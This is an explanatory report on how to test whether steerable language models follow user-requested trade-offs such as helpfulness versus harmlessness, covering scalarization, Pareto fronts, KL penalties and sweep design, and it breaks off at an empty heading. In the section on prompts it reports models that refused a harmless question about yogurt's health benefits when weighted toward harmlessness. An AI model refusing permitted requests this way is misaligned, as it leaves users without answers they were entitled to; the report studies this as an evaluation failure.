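# Measuring how faithfully steerable language models respond to requested trade-offs

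## What it means to ask a language model for a trade-off

A steerable language model lets its user say, at the time of use, how much each of several competing qualities should count in the answer. Users usually express this as numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for humor. A steerable model is supposed to offer a range of balances between such qualities, whereas an ordinary chat model has only the one its developers fixed during training.

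In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to respond to numbers of this sort. One example prompt is a question about how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model's advice is to approach slowly, distract the animal with food, or scare it away with a pole. With all the weight on humor, the advice is a really big hat. With the weight split equally, the advice is enchantments, as in a fantasy video game, or else leather armour or a helmet.

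He and colleagues read the half-and-half answer as light-hearted with no loss of usefulness. That seems generous, since the answer includes a regeneration spell, which is no use to someone near a crocodile. Even the "helpful" answer is poor safety advice, though safety was not one of the two qualities being traded off. Three answers picked for a case study can't establish whether the model follows its numbers faithfully, but they illustrate what the numbers are meant to change.

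### The basic terms

An *objective* is one quality of a response that has its own score, such as humor, helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, which is trained on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Training then adjusts the reward r to raise log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If a humor reward model gives the hat answer 2.0 and the pole answer 1.0, the gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person would pick the hat answer as funnier. Because only the gap matters, adding 5 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A humor score of 2.0 therefore means little by itself and need not be comparable with a helpfulness score of 2.0. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues,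 2025), for instance, scales all its rewards to roughly the range 0 to 1.

A *preference weight* is the number a user gives an objective to say how much it should count, and the weights for all objectives form the *preference weight vector*. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. With two objectives, the possible vectors lie on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three they fill a triangle. The set of possible vectors is called a simplex, and each of its corners gives all the weight to one objective.

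*Linear scalarization* combines several rewards into one by multiplying each by its preference weight and adding the results. Here are invented scores for three candidate answers, with their totals at two settings of the (humor, helpfulness) weights.

| Answer | Humor | Helpfulness | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | Total at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
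| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

B has the highest total at equal weights, and A has the highest at (0.2, 0.8). C cannot have the highest total at any setting, because B scores higher on both objectives.

The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable score combinations in which no objective can improve without a loss on another. If A, B and C were the only answers possible, A and B would make up the front. In published tests, each point on the front is normally an average over many prompts at one weight setting. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that a language model's true front is unknown, because better data or a better algorithm could push it outward. The paper therefore defines the front relative to a training procedure. A plotted "Pareto front" contains the best combinations found in a particular set of runs.

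The last term is the *KL penalty*. A model trained only to maximize reward can drift into odd text that scores well, so training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. It maximizes r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the penalty with β = 0.01, the value Gupta and colleagues use, is 0.046 reward points, which is very little on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1 it is 0.46. So β limits how far any preference weight can move the model, and the user normally never sees it.

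### How a preference weight reaches the text

Researchers have found several ways to make a model's answer depend on the requested number. The older methods, all from 2024 or before, now serve mostly as baselines in papers that propose newer ones.

The most direct way to offer different trade-offs is to train a separate model for every weight vector. Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) fixes the weights and trains one model on the weighted sum of the rewards. The model never receives the weights as input, so the user steers by choosing which model to run. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, treat MORLHF as the ideal that methods using less compute try to match, because it optimizes a model for each setting it offers. Their eleven runs on LLaMA-2-7B, one for each step of 0.1 between helpfulness and harmlessness, took about 102 GPU-hours.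 Three objectives at the same spacing would need 66 runs.

Rewarded Soups needs only one training run per objective. Rame and colleagues train a specialist for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' parameters. For weights of (0.3, 0.7), each parameter of the merged model is 0.3 times its value in the humor specialist plus 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness specialist. It isn't obvious that this should work, because a neural network is not a linear function of its parameters. Their working hypothesis is that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores, and they check this task by task. With LLaMA-7B on two summarization tasks, the merged models produced a front of much the same shape as separate training runs at several weights. On the other text tasks with two rewards, they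 compared the merged models with only a single run at equal weights. The hypothesis also depends on the shared starting model, and it fails for networks trained from scratch. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of compute, Rewarded Soups took under 19 GPU-hours.

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), from 2024, keeps the specialists separate and mixes their predictions. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token MOD takes a weighted average of the specialists' logits, the raw scores behind their next-token probabilities. If the humor specialist gives odds of 4 to 1 for "hat" over "pole" and the helpfulness specialist gives 4 to 1 for "pole", equal weights produce even odds, and a humor weight of 0.75 produces 2 to 1 for "hat". The drawback is that every specialist has to run for every token.

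Other methods put the numbers in the prompt and train a single model to act on them. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), also from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt rather than preference weights. Reward models score a stock of answers, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce each answer when its scores appear in the prompt. At the time of use, a separate function converts the user's preference weights into target scores, which requires the range of each reward.

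Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, puts the preference weights into a short prefix, with one number after "Helpfulness:" and another after "Harmlessness:". In each training step it draws a random weight vector, rounds it to one decimal place, and has the model write two answers. Reward models score both answers without seeing the prefix, and the update makes the answer with the higher weighted sum more likely relative to the other. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and they say such conditioning can guide outcomes but not guarantee them. MOC, the method behind the crocodile answers, also writes preference weights into the prompt, but it trains by reinforcement learning at eleven preset vectors. Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO differs mainly in how it picks the preference weights to train on.

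The last route leaves the language model unchanged and trains a smaller helper. In *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the helper is a reward model that scores one token at a time and takes the preference weights as an input. The next token's probability is proportional to π_base × π_helper^(1/β). If the base model gives "pole" 0.3 and "hat" 0.1, while the helper at a high humor weight gives them 0.2 and 0.6, then β = 1 makes the two equally likely. Lowering β to 0.5 makes "hat" three times as likely as "pole" at the same preference weights. PARM's predecessor, GenARM, trained one helper per objective and added up their outputs, but Lin and colleagues argue that helpers trained separately can pull the text away from the requested balance. PARM uses a single helper and adjusts its parameters with a small matrix computed from the preference weights. In *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues,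 2026), all objectives share the same parameters, and the preference weights rescale and shift the helper's internal features. Training only the helper saves compute, and in both papers a 7-billion-parameter helper steers a frozen 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

These methods all accept a setting like (0.35, 0.65), but few of them train on it. An evaluator needs to know which settings a method trained on and which it interpolates, because a failure at (0.35, 0.65) has different likely causes in the two cases.

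| Method | What training produces | Where training optimized | Where it interpolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | One model per weight vector | Every vector on offer: five in the tests of He and colleagues, eleven in those of Lee and colleagues | Nowhere; the user gets one of the trained vectors |
| Rewarded Soups | One model per objective | The corners only | Everywhere else, by averaging parameters |
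| MOD | One model per objective | The corners only | Everywhere else, by averaging logits |
| RiC | One model | Score combinations that occur in its training answers | Other combinations, including those its conversion function asks for |
| MO-ODPO | One model | Randomly drawn vectors in steps of 0.1 | Between the steps |
| MOC | One model | Eleven preset vectors in steps of 0.1, corners included | Between the steps |
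| PARM, UniARM | One helper beside a frozen model | Vectors drawn from the whole simplex, for the helper alone | In the combined output, at every vector |

PARM and UniARM train their helper over the whole simplex, which appears to be the best coverage in the table after MORLHF. But this training only fits the helper to preference data, which records which of two finished answers is better on each objective. No training step scores the text that the helper and the frozen model generate together, so only testing can show whether the helper's good coverage carries over to that text.

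### Three requests that look alike

A setting of "humor 0.5, helpfulness 0.5" can mean three different things, and the methods above do not all mean the same one.

A requested trade-off can be a *relative weight*. The user then specifies how to settle conflicts between humor and helpfulness, but not how funny the answer should be. If one answer to a prompt is both the funniest and the most helpful, it is the right answer at every weight, so a model that gives it every time is behaving correctly.

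The request can specify *target levels*, such as a humor score of 0.5 and a helpfulness score of 0.5. RiC uses requests of this kind, as does SteerLM, an earlier method that writes desired attribute values into the prompt. Among the three invented answers, (0.5, 0.5) selects B when read as relative weights, because B has the highest total. When read as target levels, it selects C, whose scores are closest to the request, although B is both funnier and more helpful. Unlike relative weights, target levels can also be impossible to meet, as when a user asks for more humor and more helpfulness than any answer has.

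The number can also be the *strength of an intervention* on the model's internals. In activation steering, an experimenter multiplies a fixed direction by a chosen number and adds the result to the network's internal activations. These numbers need not sum to 1, and doubling one doubles the change added to the activations but doesn't necessarily double the humor. Lee and colleagues expressly exclude this sense. They use "steering" to mean conditioning on a stated preference, not intervening on activations or parameters.

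In practice, methods often mix relative weights, target scores and intervention strengths. Rewarded Soups takes a relative weight from the user and turns it into an intervention strength, a coefficient on the model's parameters. Rame and colleagues say that the coefficient can be set equal to the preference weight or tuned on separate samples, and this choice changes what a user who asks for 0.3 receives. MOC also starts from relative weights, but its training adds a penalty when the average reward vector is too far from the weight vector, so a weight of 0.5 also acts as a target score of 0.5. The prefix that Lee and colleagues use, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", sounds like a request for two target levels, but the training reward is an ordinary weighted sum. An evaluator who measures distance from a target in a model trained on relative weights will report errors that the training did not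 penalize.

### What an evaluator asks

Once the meaning of the request is settled, there are four things to find out, and the crocodile answers can illustrate each of them.

A model's response to a requested trade-off can be checked for order and for amount. As the humor weight goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the humor score should not fall at any step. The enchantments answer came from a setting exactly halfway between the extremes, and its scores could also lie halfway, or they could be nearly the same as those for the hat answer. A model can get every step in the right order and still make nearly all of its change in one small part of the range.

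The three answers also differ in ways that nobody requested. They are 33, 47 and 22 words long, and the second shifts to the world of a game. With only one answer per setting, we can't tell whether the preference weights or chance caused these differences.

Anyone can tell the pole from the hat, but it is much less clear whether readers could tell a humor weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7. A reward model may well measure a gap there that no reader would notice. He and colleagues grant that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but they rank their outputs with reward models, as is standard in the field.

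## What a requested weight obliges the model to do

An evaluator has to decide what a faithful response would look like before calling one unfaithful, and a request for "70% helpful, 30% harmless" doesn't settle that. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, with invented (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1). If it alternates between them at random, its score is the average. The best achievable scores lie on two line segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and the other from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0). At least four score combinations could reasonably be what the user asked for.

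| Reading | What it asks for | Correct scores in the example | Would adding 1 to every harmlessness score change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The largest value of 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × harmlessness | (0.80, 0.80) | No |
| Position | The point 70% of the way along the Pareto front, starting from the harmless end | (0.88, 0.48) | No |
| Level | A helpfulness score of 0.7 and a harmlessness score of 0.3 | (0.70, 0.30) | Yes |
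| Ratio | The best scores in the ratio 70 to 30 | (0.90, 0.39) | Yes |

### Exchange rates, positions and levels

The weighted-sum reading treats the weights as an exchange rate. At 70/30, a gain of 0.3 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.7 in harmlessness. Most of the training methods described so far optimize this sum, and it suits reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero point. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a method that trains one adapter to serve all weights, proves that shifting a reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model is best for the weighted sum. The scale of a reward still matters. If all harmlessness scores were twice as large, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would act like 0.7 and 0.6, or about 54 to 46.

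Under this reading, the right answer can stay the same over a wide range of weights. In the example, (0.8, 0.8) has the highest weighted sum at every helpfulness weight from 0.2 to 0.8. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which proposes a different way to train steerable models, objects that weighted sums misrepresent human preferences because very different answers can get the same total. At 70/30, for instance, scores of (0.3, 1) and (0.6, 0.3) both come to 0.51. This tie is a problem if the user had a particular kind of compromise in mind, but if the user meant the weights as an exchange rate, either answer will do.

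The position reading comes from *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026). As the weight changes, the resulting point moves along the front, usually at an uneven rate. *SURF* defines Φ(w) as the fraction of the front's length covered between weight 0 and weight w, so a user who wants to be 70% of the way along gets the weight at which Φ(w) = 0.7. Equal steps in the request then produce equal distances along the front. But someone has to map the front first, and the conversion works only if the point moves smoothly, which it does not in the example because of the sharp corner. Distance also depends on reward units. If the helpfulness scores were ten times as large, the halfway point would move from (0.8, 0.8) to about (0.51, 0.87) in the original units. With three objectives, the front is normally a surface, and "70% of the way along" no longer identifies a single point.

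A stated level is the easiest request to check, since the evaluator can compare a single answer with it. It suits attributes such as length or formality, where a user wants a certain amount and more isn't better. He et al. mention methods that use word labels such as "formality: high" in this way, and say these labels are less precise but easier to interpret. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a level is an odd thing to want, because it can rule out an answer that is better on both.

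### Ratios and MOC's training target

Most people probably read "70/30" as a ratio, which works well for things they can count. He et al. introduce MOC with Fishwood, a game in which a fisherman spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood and succeeds half the time, so he collects 100 items on average. Someone who asks for 70% wood presumably expects about 70 wood and 30 fish, but the weighted sum 0.7 × wood + 0.3 × fish is largest at 100 wood and no fish. He et al. trained nine agents on weighted sums of this kind, and each tended to collect mostly wood or mostly fish. MOC's single agent stayed close to the requested ratios.

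Weighted sums do not always fail this way. Jiang and colleagues ran the same game with evenly spaced weights and got points all along the front, with the largest gap only 1.75 times the smallest. The likely reason is that a regularization term, such as a KL penalty, rounds off a straight front. The result depends heavily on the strength of that term, β. Suppose a model starts out choosing wood or fish with equal probability and receives one unit of reward for either. At a wood weight of 0.7, the best model chooses wood 60% of the time if β = 1 and 98% of the time if β = 0.1. Some value of β in between would produce 70%, but the match with the requested weight would be a coincidence.

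MOC writes the ratio into its training objective. It maximizes

c₁ × (weighted sum of the usual training objectives) − c₂ × max(0, MSE − 0.1),

where MSE is the mean squared gap between the model's average rewards and the requested weights, and 0.1 is a tolerance. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ sum to 1, and the algorithm keeps resetting them in search of an update that improves both terms. For a request of (0.7, 0.3), average rewards of (1.0, 0.6) have an MSE of 0.09 and incur no penalty. Rewards of (1.4, 0.6) are in exactly the requested ratio, yet their MSE is 0.29, and the penalty pushes both of them down. The target is therefore a level as well as a ratio.

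How good an answer that level requires depends on the reward units. MOC converts each reward to (r − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1, using a running mean and standard deviation, so an average answer scores 1. A target of 0.7 is then 0.6 standard deviations below average, and a target of 0.3 is 1.4 below. Even a user who puts all the weight on helpfulness gets a target of only average helpfulness. The trained model can do better than its target, since the first term still pushes the weighted reward up and the tolerance leaves some room. But if MOC left out the "+ 1", a target of 0.7 would be 1.4 standard deviations above average, and the human comparisons give no reason to prefer either convention. MOC's outputs can still follow the requested order, and in He and colleagues' tests they do, but their distance from the target is weak evidence of whether users got what they asked for.

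Measuring how far each score falls short of the best possible value keeps the ratio idea without an arbitrary zero point. *Tchebycheff scalarization* minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. In Fishwood, where the best possible haul of either item is 100, 70 wood and 30 fish leave shortfalls of 30 and 70. With weights of 0.7 for wood and 0.3 for fish, both weighted shortfalls are 21, and any other mix makes one of them larger. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend this objective for reinforcement learning because its weights give more control over the solutions than those of a weighted sum. It is difficult to apply to language models because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, nobody knows the highest achievable reward.

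### What a perfect weighted-sum model guarantees

When training includes a KL penalty, even a model trained perfectly on the weighted sum can score lower on an objective after that objective's weight goes up. The derivation and worked example below are this report's own, but they start from a standard argument that Jiang and colleagues also use.

Let w be the weight on objective 1 and 1 − w the weight on objective 2. Write R₁(w) and R₂(w) for the average rewards of the best model at weight w, and K(w) for its KL divergence from the starting model, which is the quantity that β multiplies in the penalty. Now take a larger weight w′. By definition, the best model at w does at least as well at weight w as the best model at w′ does:

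w R₁(w) + (1 − w) R₂(w) − βK(w) ≥ w R₁(w′) + (1 − w) R₂(w′) − βK(w′)

At weight w′ the advantage is the other way round:

w′ R₁(w′) + (1 − w′) R₂(w′) − βK(w′) ≥ w′ R₁(w) + (1 − w′) R₂(w) − βK(w)

Adding the two inequalities puts both KL terms on both sides, so they cancel. The rest rearranges to

(w′ − w) × {[R₁(w′) − R₂(w′)] − [R₁(w) − R₂(w)]} ≥ 0.

Since w′ is larger than w, the difference R₁ − R₂ cannot fall. This holds whatever the shape of the front and however capable the models are, provided both are the best available from the same set. With more objectives, the change in each weight times the change in its reward, summed over all objectives, cannot be negative.

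Real training stops short of the optimum, which weakens the guarantee. If each model misses its best possible value by up to ε, then R₁ − R₂ can fall by as much as 2ε / (w′ − w). With ε = 0.01 and weights 0.1 apart, that allows a drop of 0.2. Comparing weights further apart gives a stricter test.

R₁ has no such protection by itself. If the model can produce any distribution over responses, the best one at weight w gives response y a probability proportional to

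π₀(y|x) × exp{[w r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) r₂(x, y)] / β}.

Differentiating the average of r₁ with respect to w gives

dR₁/dw = Cov(r₁, r₁ − r₂) / β = [Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂)] / β,

where the variance and covariance are taken over the model's responses to a prompt, and then averaged over prompts. The derivative is negative whenever Cov(r₁, r₂) is larger than Var(r₁). This happens when the two rewards tend to agree about which responses are good and r₂ varies more than r₁.

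In one example, two responses have rewards (r₁, r₂) of (1, 2) and (0, 0), the starting model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1.

| Weight on objective 1 | Probability of the better response | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | KL divergence | r₁ − KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 | −0.88 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.64 | −0.82 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 | −0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

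As the weight on objective 1 rises from 0 to 1, its average reward drops from 0.88 to 0.73, so a perfect optimizer fails a naive monotonicity test. Both objectives favor the same response, but objective 2 favors it by 2 points and objective 1 by only 1. Moving weight to objective 1 therefore shrinks that response's weighted reward advantage relative to the KL penalty, and the model moves back toward its even starting distribution. A plot of raw rewards would look even worse, because the model scores lower on both objectives at weight 1 than at weight 0.

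The last column of the table does rise. Jiang and colleagues prove monotonicity for each objective with the KL term included, but their result doesn't extend to raw reward. An evaluator who knows β and can run the starting model could test the objective with its KL term directly. Otherwise, R₁ − R₂ is safer to test, in the reward units used for training, because no guarantee covers a held-out scorer.

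How often this matters depends on the objectives. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict across the responses to a prompt, their covariance is negative and R₁ has to rise. The problem arises when the objectives largely agree, for instance because both reward models give garbled text low scores. The drop also shrinks quickly as β decreases, and in the example it is less than 0.0001 at β = 0.1.

### When a weighted sum misses part of the front

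The guarantee covers the direction in which rewards move, but not how much of the front the weights can reach. If the middle response in the opening example scored (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.8, 0.8), it would still belong to the Pareto front of single responses, because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. But its weighted sum would be 0.4 at every setting, and the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5, so no weight would select it. *ParetoHqD* raises this objection for language models, noting that only the endpoints of the front can be selected when it curves toward the origin. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) had already demonstrated the effect on a synthetic problem, where 100 runs produced only extreme solutions.

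Random mixing removes the dent. A model that gives the (1, 0) response half the time and the (0, 1) response the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. Zhong and colleagues use this idea to prove that weighted sums recover the whole front. If a language model can represent any distribution over responses, then for any two models there is a third that imitates one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Its expected rewards are the corresponding average of theirs, so the set of achievable scores is convex, or free of dents. Any point on the front therefore has a straight line through it that keeps the whole set on one side, and the line's slope gives the weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum. Zhong and colleagues also treat the mixture's KL-penalized objective as exactly the average of the two models' objectives. It is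 actually at least as good as the average, because mixing two distributions never raises the KL divergence above the average of theirs, but the conclusion still holds.

Jiang and colleagues use *hidden convexity* to show that every point on the front of the KL-penalized objectives is best at some weight. The training problem is generally non-convex when written in terms of the model's choice probabilities, so they rewrite it in terms of how often each pair of situation and action occurs. For a language model, the situation would be the text so far and the action would be the next token. The possible frequencies form a convex set, the rewards are linear in them, and the KL penalty adds enough curvature to leave exactly one best model for each weight. The rewriting requires the model to reach every situation with at least some minimum probability.

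Both arguments assume a model with few limits on what it can represent. Zhong and colleagues call their assumptions "easy to satisfy", but one assumption is that the adapted model attains the maximum of the weighted sum at every weight. Panacea has to do this with small matrices added to a frozen model, and the preference weights enter only as a few scaling factors in each matrix. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) gives reason to doubt that weighted sums can reach the whole front when a model is limited. It proves that for linear networks trained on several tasks, they generally cannot, whatever weights are used. It also calls for a theory of why weighted sums still do well on modern networks. Zhong and colleagues found convex fronts in their experiments, but this is weak evidence where they trained on weighted sums, because exact maximizers of a weighted sum can never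 lie in a dent in the front. A dent would show up only as a gap between points.

A different training objective can, in principle, get around this limit. Exact Pareto Optimal search aims for a particular solution for each preference vector and does not need the front to be convex. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares it with linear scalarization for reducing bias in neural networks. The two methods produced similar fronts, but the exact search needed fewer preference vectors to cover a good part of its front. The exact search's guarantee applied only to the training data.

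Deterministic output is a separate problem that a larger model would not solve. Qiu and colleagues construct an example in which weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies if the policy must always take the same action in the same situation. A language model under greedy decoding has this restriction because it always picks the most probable next token. Averaging over prompts helps somewhat, because a deterministic model can still favor helpfulness on half the prompts and harmlessness on the other half. For a single prompt, weighted sums can still miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

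Sampling can achieve the requested balance on average without giving it to any user. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for decision problems with long-run average costs, a best solution can always be a mixture of deterministic policies, with no more policies than objectives. The ratio reading's answer in the opening example, (0.90, 0.39), is such a mixture. A model can achieve it by giving the (1, 0) response about 52% of the time and the (0.8, 0.8) response otherwise. Roughly half the users would then get an answer with a harmlessness score of 0, and an evaluator who looked only at averages would not notice.

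## Setting up the test

The basic experiment is a *sweep*, a series of runs in which only the preference weights change. Before the first run, the evaluator must choose the weights, prompts, scoring scale, number of repeats and models to compare against. Some of these choices can change the result as much as the model being tested does.

### Weights

Most sweeps use an even grid. For two objectives, Lee and colleagues test 11 settings in steps of 0.1, as do He and colleagues. A grid that fine would require many more tests with three objectives, so Lee and colleagues test 13 points spread over the corners, edges and interior of the triangle of possible trade-offs. He and colleagues test 11 points, and the only ones on the edges are the corners and midpoints.

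If a model makes most of its change between 0.4 and 0.5, an eleven-point sweep shows the jump but not how scores change within it. An efficient approach is to run the evenly spaced settings first, then add settings where neighboring average scores differ most, until the gaps are close to the noise level. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) shows what a coarse grid can miss, although it varies intervention strengths rather than relative weights. Helpfulness and harmlessness at first seemed to have almost no trade-off, but mild trade-offs appeared when the researchers varied the strengths in finer steps.

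The sweep should also include weights that the model never trained on. To test MOC and RiC on such weights, He et al. drew four groups of random numbers between 1 and 100 and divided each number by 100 to get the weight on the first objective. They ran each group on two objective pairs, which gave eight cases, and used rank correlation to measure whether the outputs followed the requested order. MOC's outputs did in all eight cases, and RiC's did in three. The correlations vary in steps of 0.2, which suggests that each group had five weights.

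This is a weak test of interpolation. MOC was trained on every multiple of 0.1, so every test weight is within 0.05 of a trained one, and a model that rounded each request to the nearest trained weight could do just as well. The paper's sample answers for unseen weights use 0.91, 0.84, 0.60, 0.43 and 0.03, although 0.60 is a trained weight. These would round to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. He and colleagues also report no significant loss of quality, but they warn against comparing these quality scores with those for trained weights, so it's unclear what the loss would be measured against.

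A better test is to request several values between two neighboring trained values, such as 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38. If the model rounds to the nearest trained value, its behavior will change only once across these requests. The differences are small, so detecting them takes many prompts. The most demanding version leaves a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, out of training, but only people who can retrain the model can run it.

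### Prompts

The objectives don't conflict in many prompts, so the average change in score depends on the share of such prompts in the test set. Suppose that moving all the weight to harmlessness raises the harmlessness score by 1 point on prompts with a conflict and does not change it on the rest. The average rise for the same model is then 0.3 points if 30% of the prompts have a conflict and 0.6 points if 60% do.

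When a prompt involves no conflict, a response that changes with the weights can be an error. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of assistant conversations, refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt when the weights favored harmlessness. The reward model used in training gives these refusals a high score, but a second harmlessness model not used in training penalizes them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is right. Prompts without a conflict are worth keeping as a separate group because a faithful model's responses to them should change little.

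To separate the two groups, the evaluator needs a definition of conflict. A prompt forces a trade-off only if no available response is best on both objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines conflict for pairs of responses, where two objectives conflict if a different response scores higher on each. That definition works for the paper's purpose, choosing which pairs to label, but a conflicting pair doesn't show that the prompt forces a trade-off. If three responses score (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the objectives conflict on the last two, yet the first response is best at every weight.

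Checking this requires sampling many responses to each prompt and scoring them all. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt. A language model graded helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a safety classifier marked each response safe or unsafe. On safety prompts, over 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness grade, and more samples did not raise the best grades. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits which combinations of scores are reachable. But their samples show only what their model could reach, and a different model might produce a response that is both safe and helpful.

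Sixteen responses are probably enough for sorting prompts, but they should come from several models and include both ends of the sweep. If the only source is a starting model that never refuses, a harmful request will appear to involve no conflict, because the sample contains no safe response. Score gaps smaller than the noise should count as ties. The evaluator should then measure movement on fresh responses, since some prompts will be in the conflict group by chance.

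The right balance may also differ from prompt to prompt. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt alone. They compute its training targets by applying a softmax function to the reward scores of responses that people preferred, which gives weights that sum to 1. This supports reporting results by type of prompt, but the inferred weights are not a reliable way to sort prompts. With a softmax temperature of 1, adding 1 to every harmlessness score multiplies the inferred weight of harmlessness relative to the others by about 2.7, even though it changes no comparison between responses.

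### Do the scorers conflict at all?

Sometimes two objectives hardly conflict on any prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by scoring responses from their starting model, which had not been optimized for either objective in a pair. They measured how often the two reward models ranked two responses in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Prompts | Pair of scorers | Same order | Rank correlation |
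|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless and helpful | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmless and helpful | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humor and helpful | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor and helpful | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | A second summary scorer and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

The scorers are close to independent on the Reddit summaries, which Lee and colleagues say leaves little trade-off between them. With the second summary scorer, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight. Even MORLHF, which uses a separate model for each weight, produced results that varied only slightly.

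Near-independence can't be the whole explanation. By the covariance formula derived earlier, an ideally trained model's average score on a reward still rises with that reward's weight when the covariance is zero, so independent scorers should leave plenty of room to steer. Perhaps the rewards vary little among short summaries of the same post. Or perhaps it is easy to score well on both, so that training reaches the top of both scales and leaves no trade-off. Either way, the MORLHF result suggests that MAESTRO's collapse is not mainly a failure to respond to the weights. The separately trained models are a stronger check than a correlation, which is still useful as a warning.

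These figures also depend on the scorers, which may not measure the qualities they are named after. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model trained for harmlessness outperformed one trained for helpfulness on several helpfulness tests, namely those designed to penalize answers that look helpful but are imprecise. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the humor scorer favors brief, casual replies and the helpfulness scorer favors detail, so length presumably explains some of their conflict. An evaluator can check this by recomputing the correlation among responses of similar length to the same prompt.

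### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw reward scores keep the arbitrary units used in training. Here are the same invented humor scores in two units.

| Units | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Slope | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward points | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Tenths of a point | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

The slope is ten times larger in the second row, but the order is the same. A claim that humor responds more strongly than helpfulness is therefore meaningful only if both are on a common scale.

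*Min-max normalization* computes (r − min) / (max − min), which puts scores between 0 and 1, but a single extreme response can compress all the other scores into a narrow range. The *z-score*, (r − mean) / standard deviation, is less sensitive to one outlier and measures how unusual a score is. *Rank normalization* replaces a score with the share of reference responses that score lower. The result doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps responses in the same order, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores.

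To choose which weights to train on, Lee and colleagues compare each response with the others in its batch and average σ(τ × score gap), where σ is the logistic function as before. At τ = 1, beating another response by 1 point counts as 0.73 and beating it by 3 points counts as 0.95, whereas a pure rank would count both as 1. A larger τ brings the measure closer to a pure rank.

The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation used to normalize scores should come from one fixed set of responses, such as the starting model's answers to the test prompts. If the evaluator normalizes each model by its own range, a model whose scores span 0.02 points and one whose scores span 2 points will both appear to go from 0 to 1.

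Some changes of scale aren't linear. Lee and colleagues' humor score is a classifier's logit, which the logistic function converts to a probability. Logits of 0, 2 and 4 are evenly spaced, but the probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Changing the scale can also reverse which of two settings has the higher average. If one setting gets logits of 0 and 4 on two prompts and another gets 1.9 on both, the first has the higher average logit (2 against 1.9) but the lower average probability (0.74 against 0.87). The evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the results.

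### Measuring the noise

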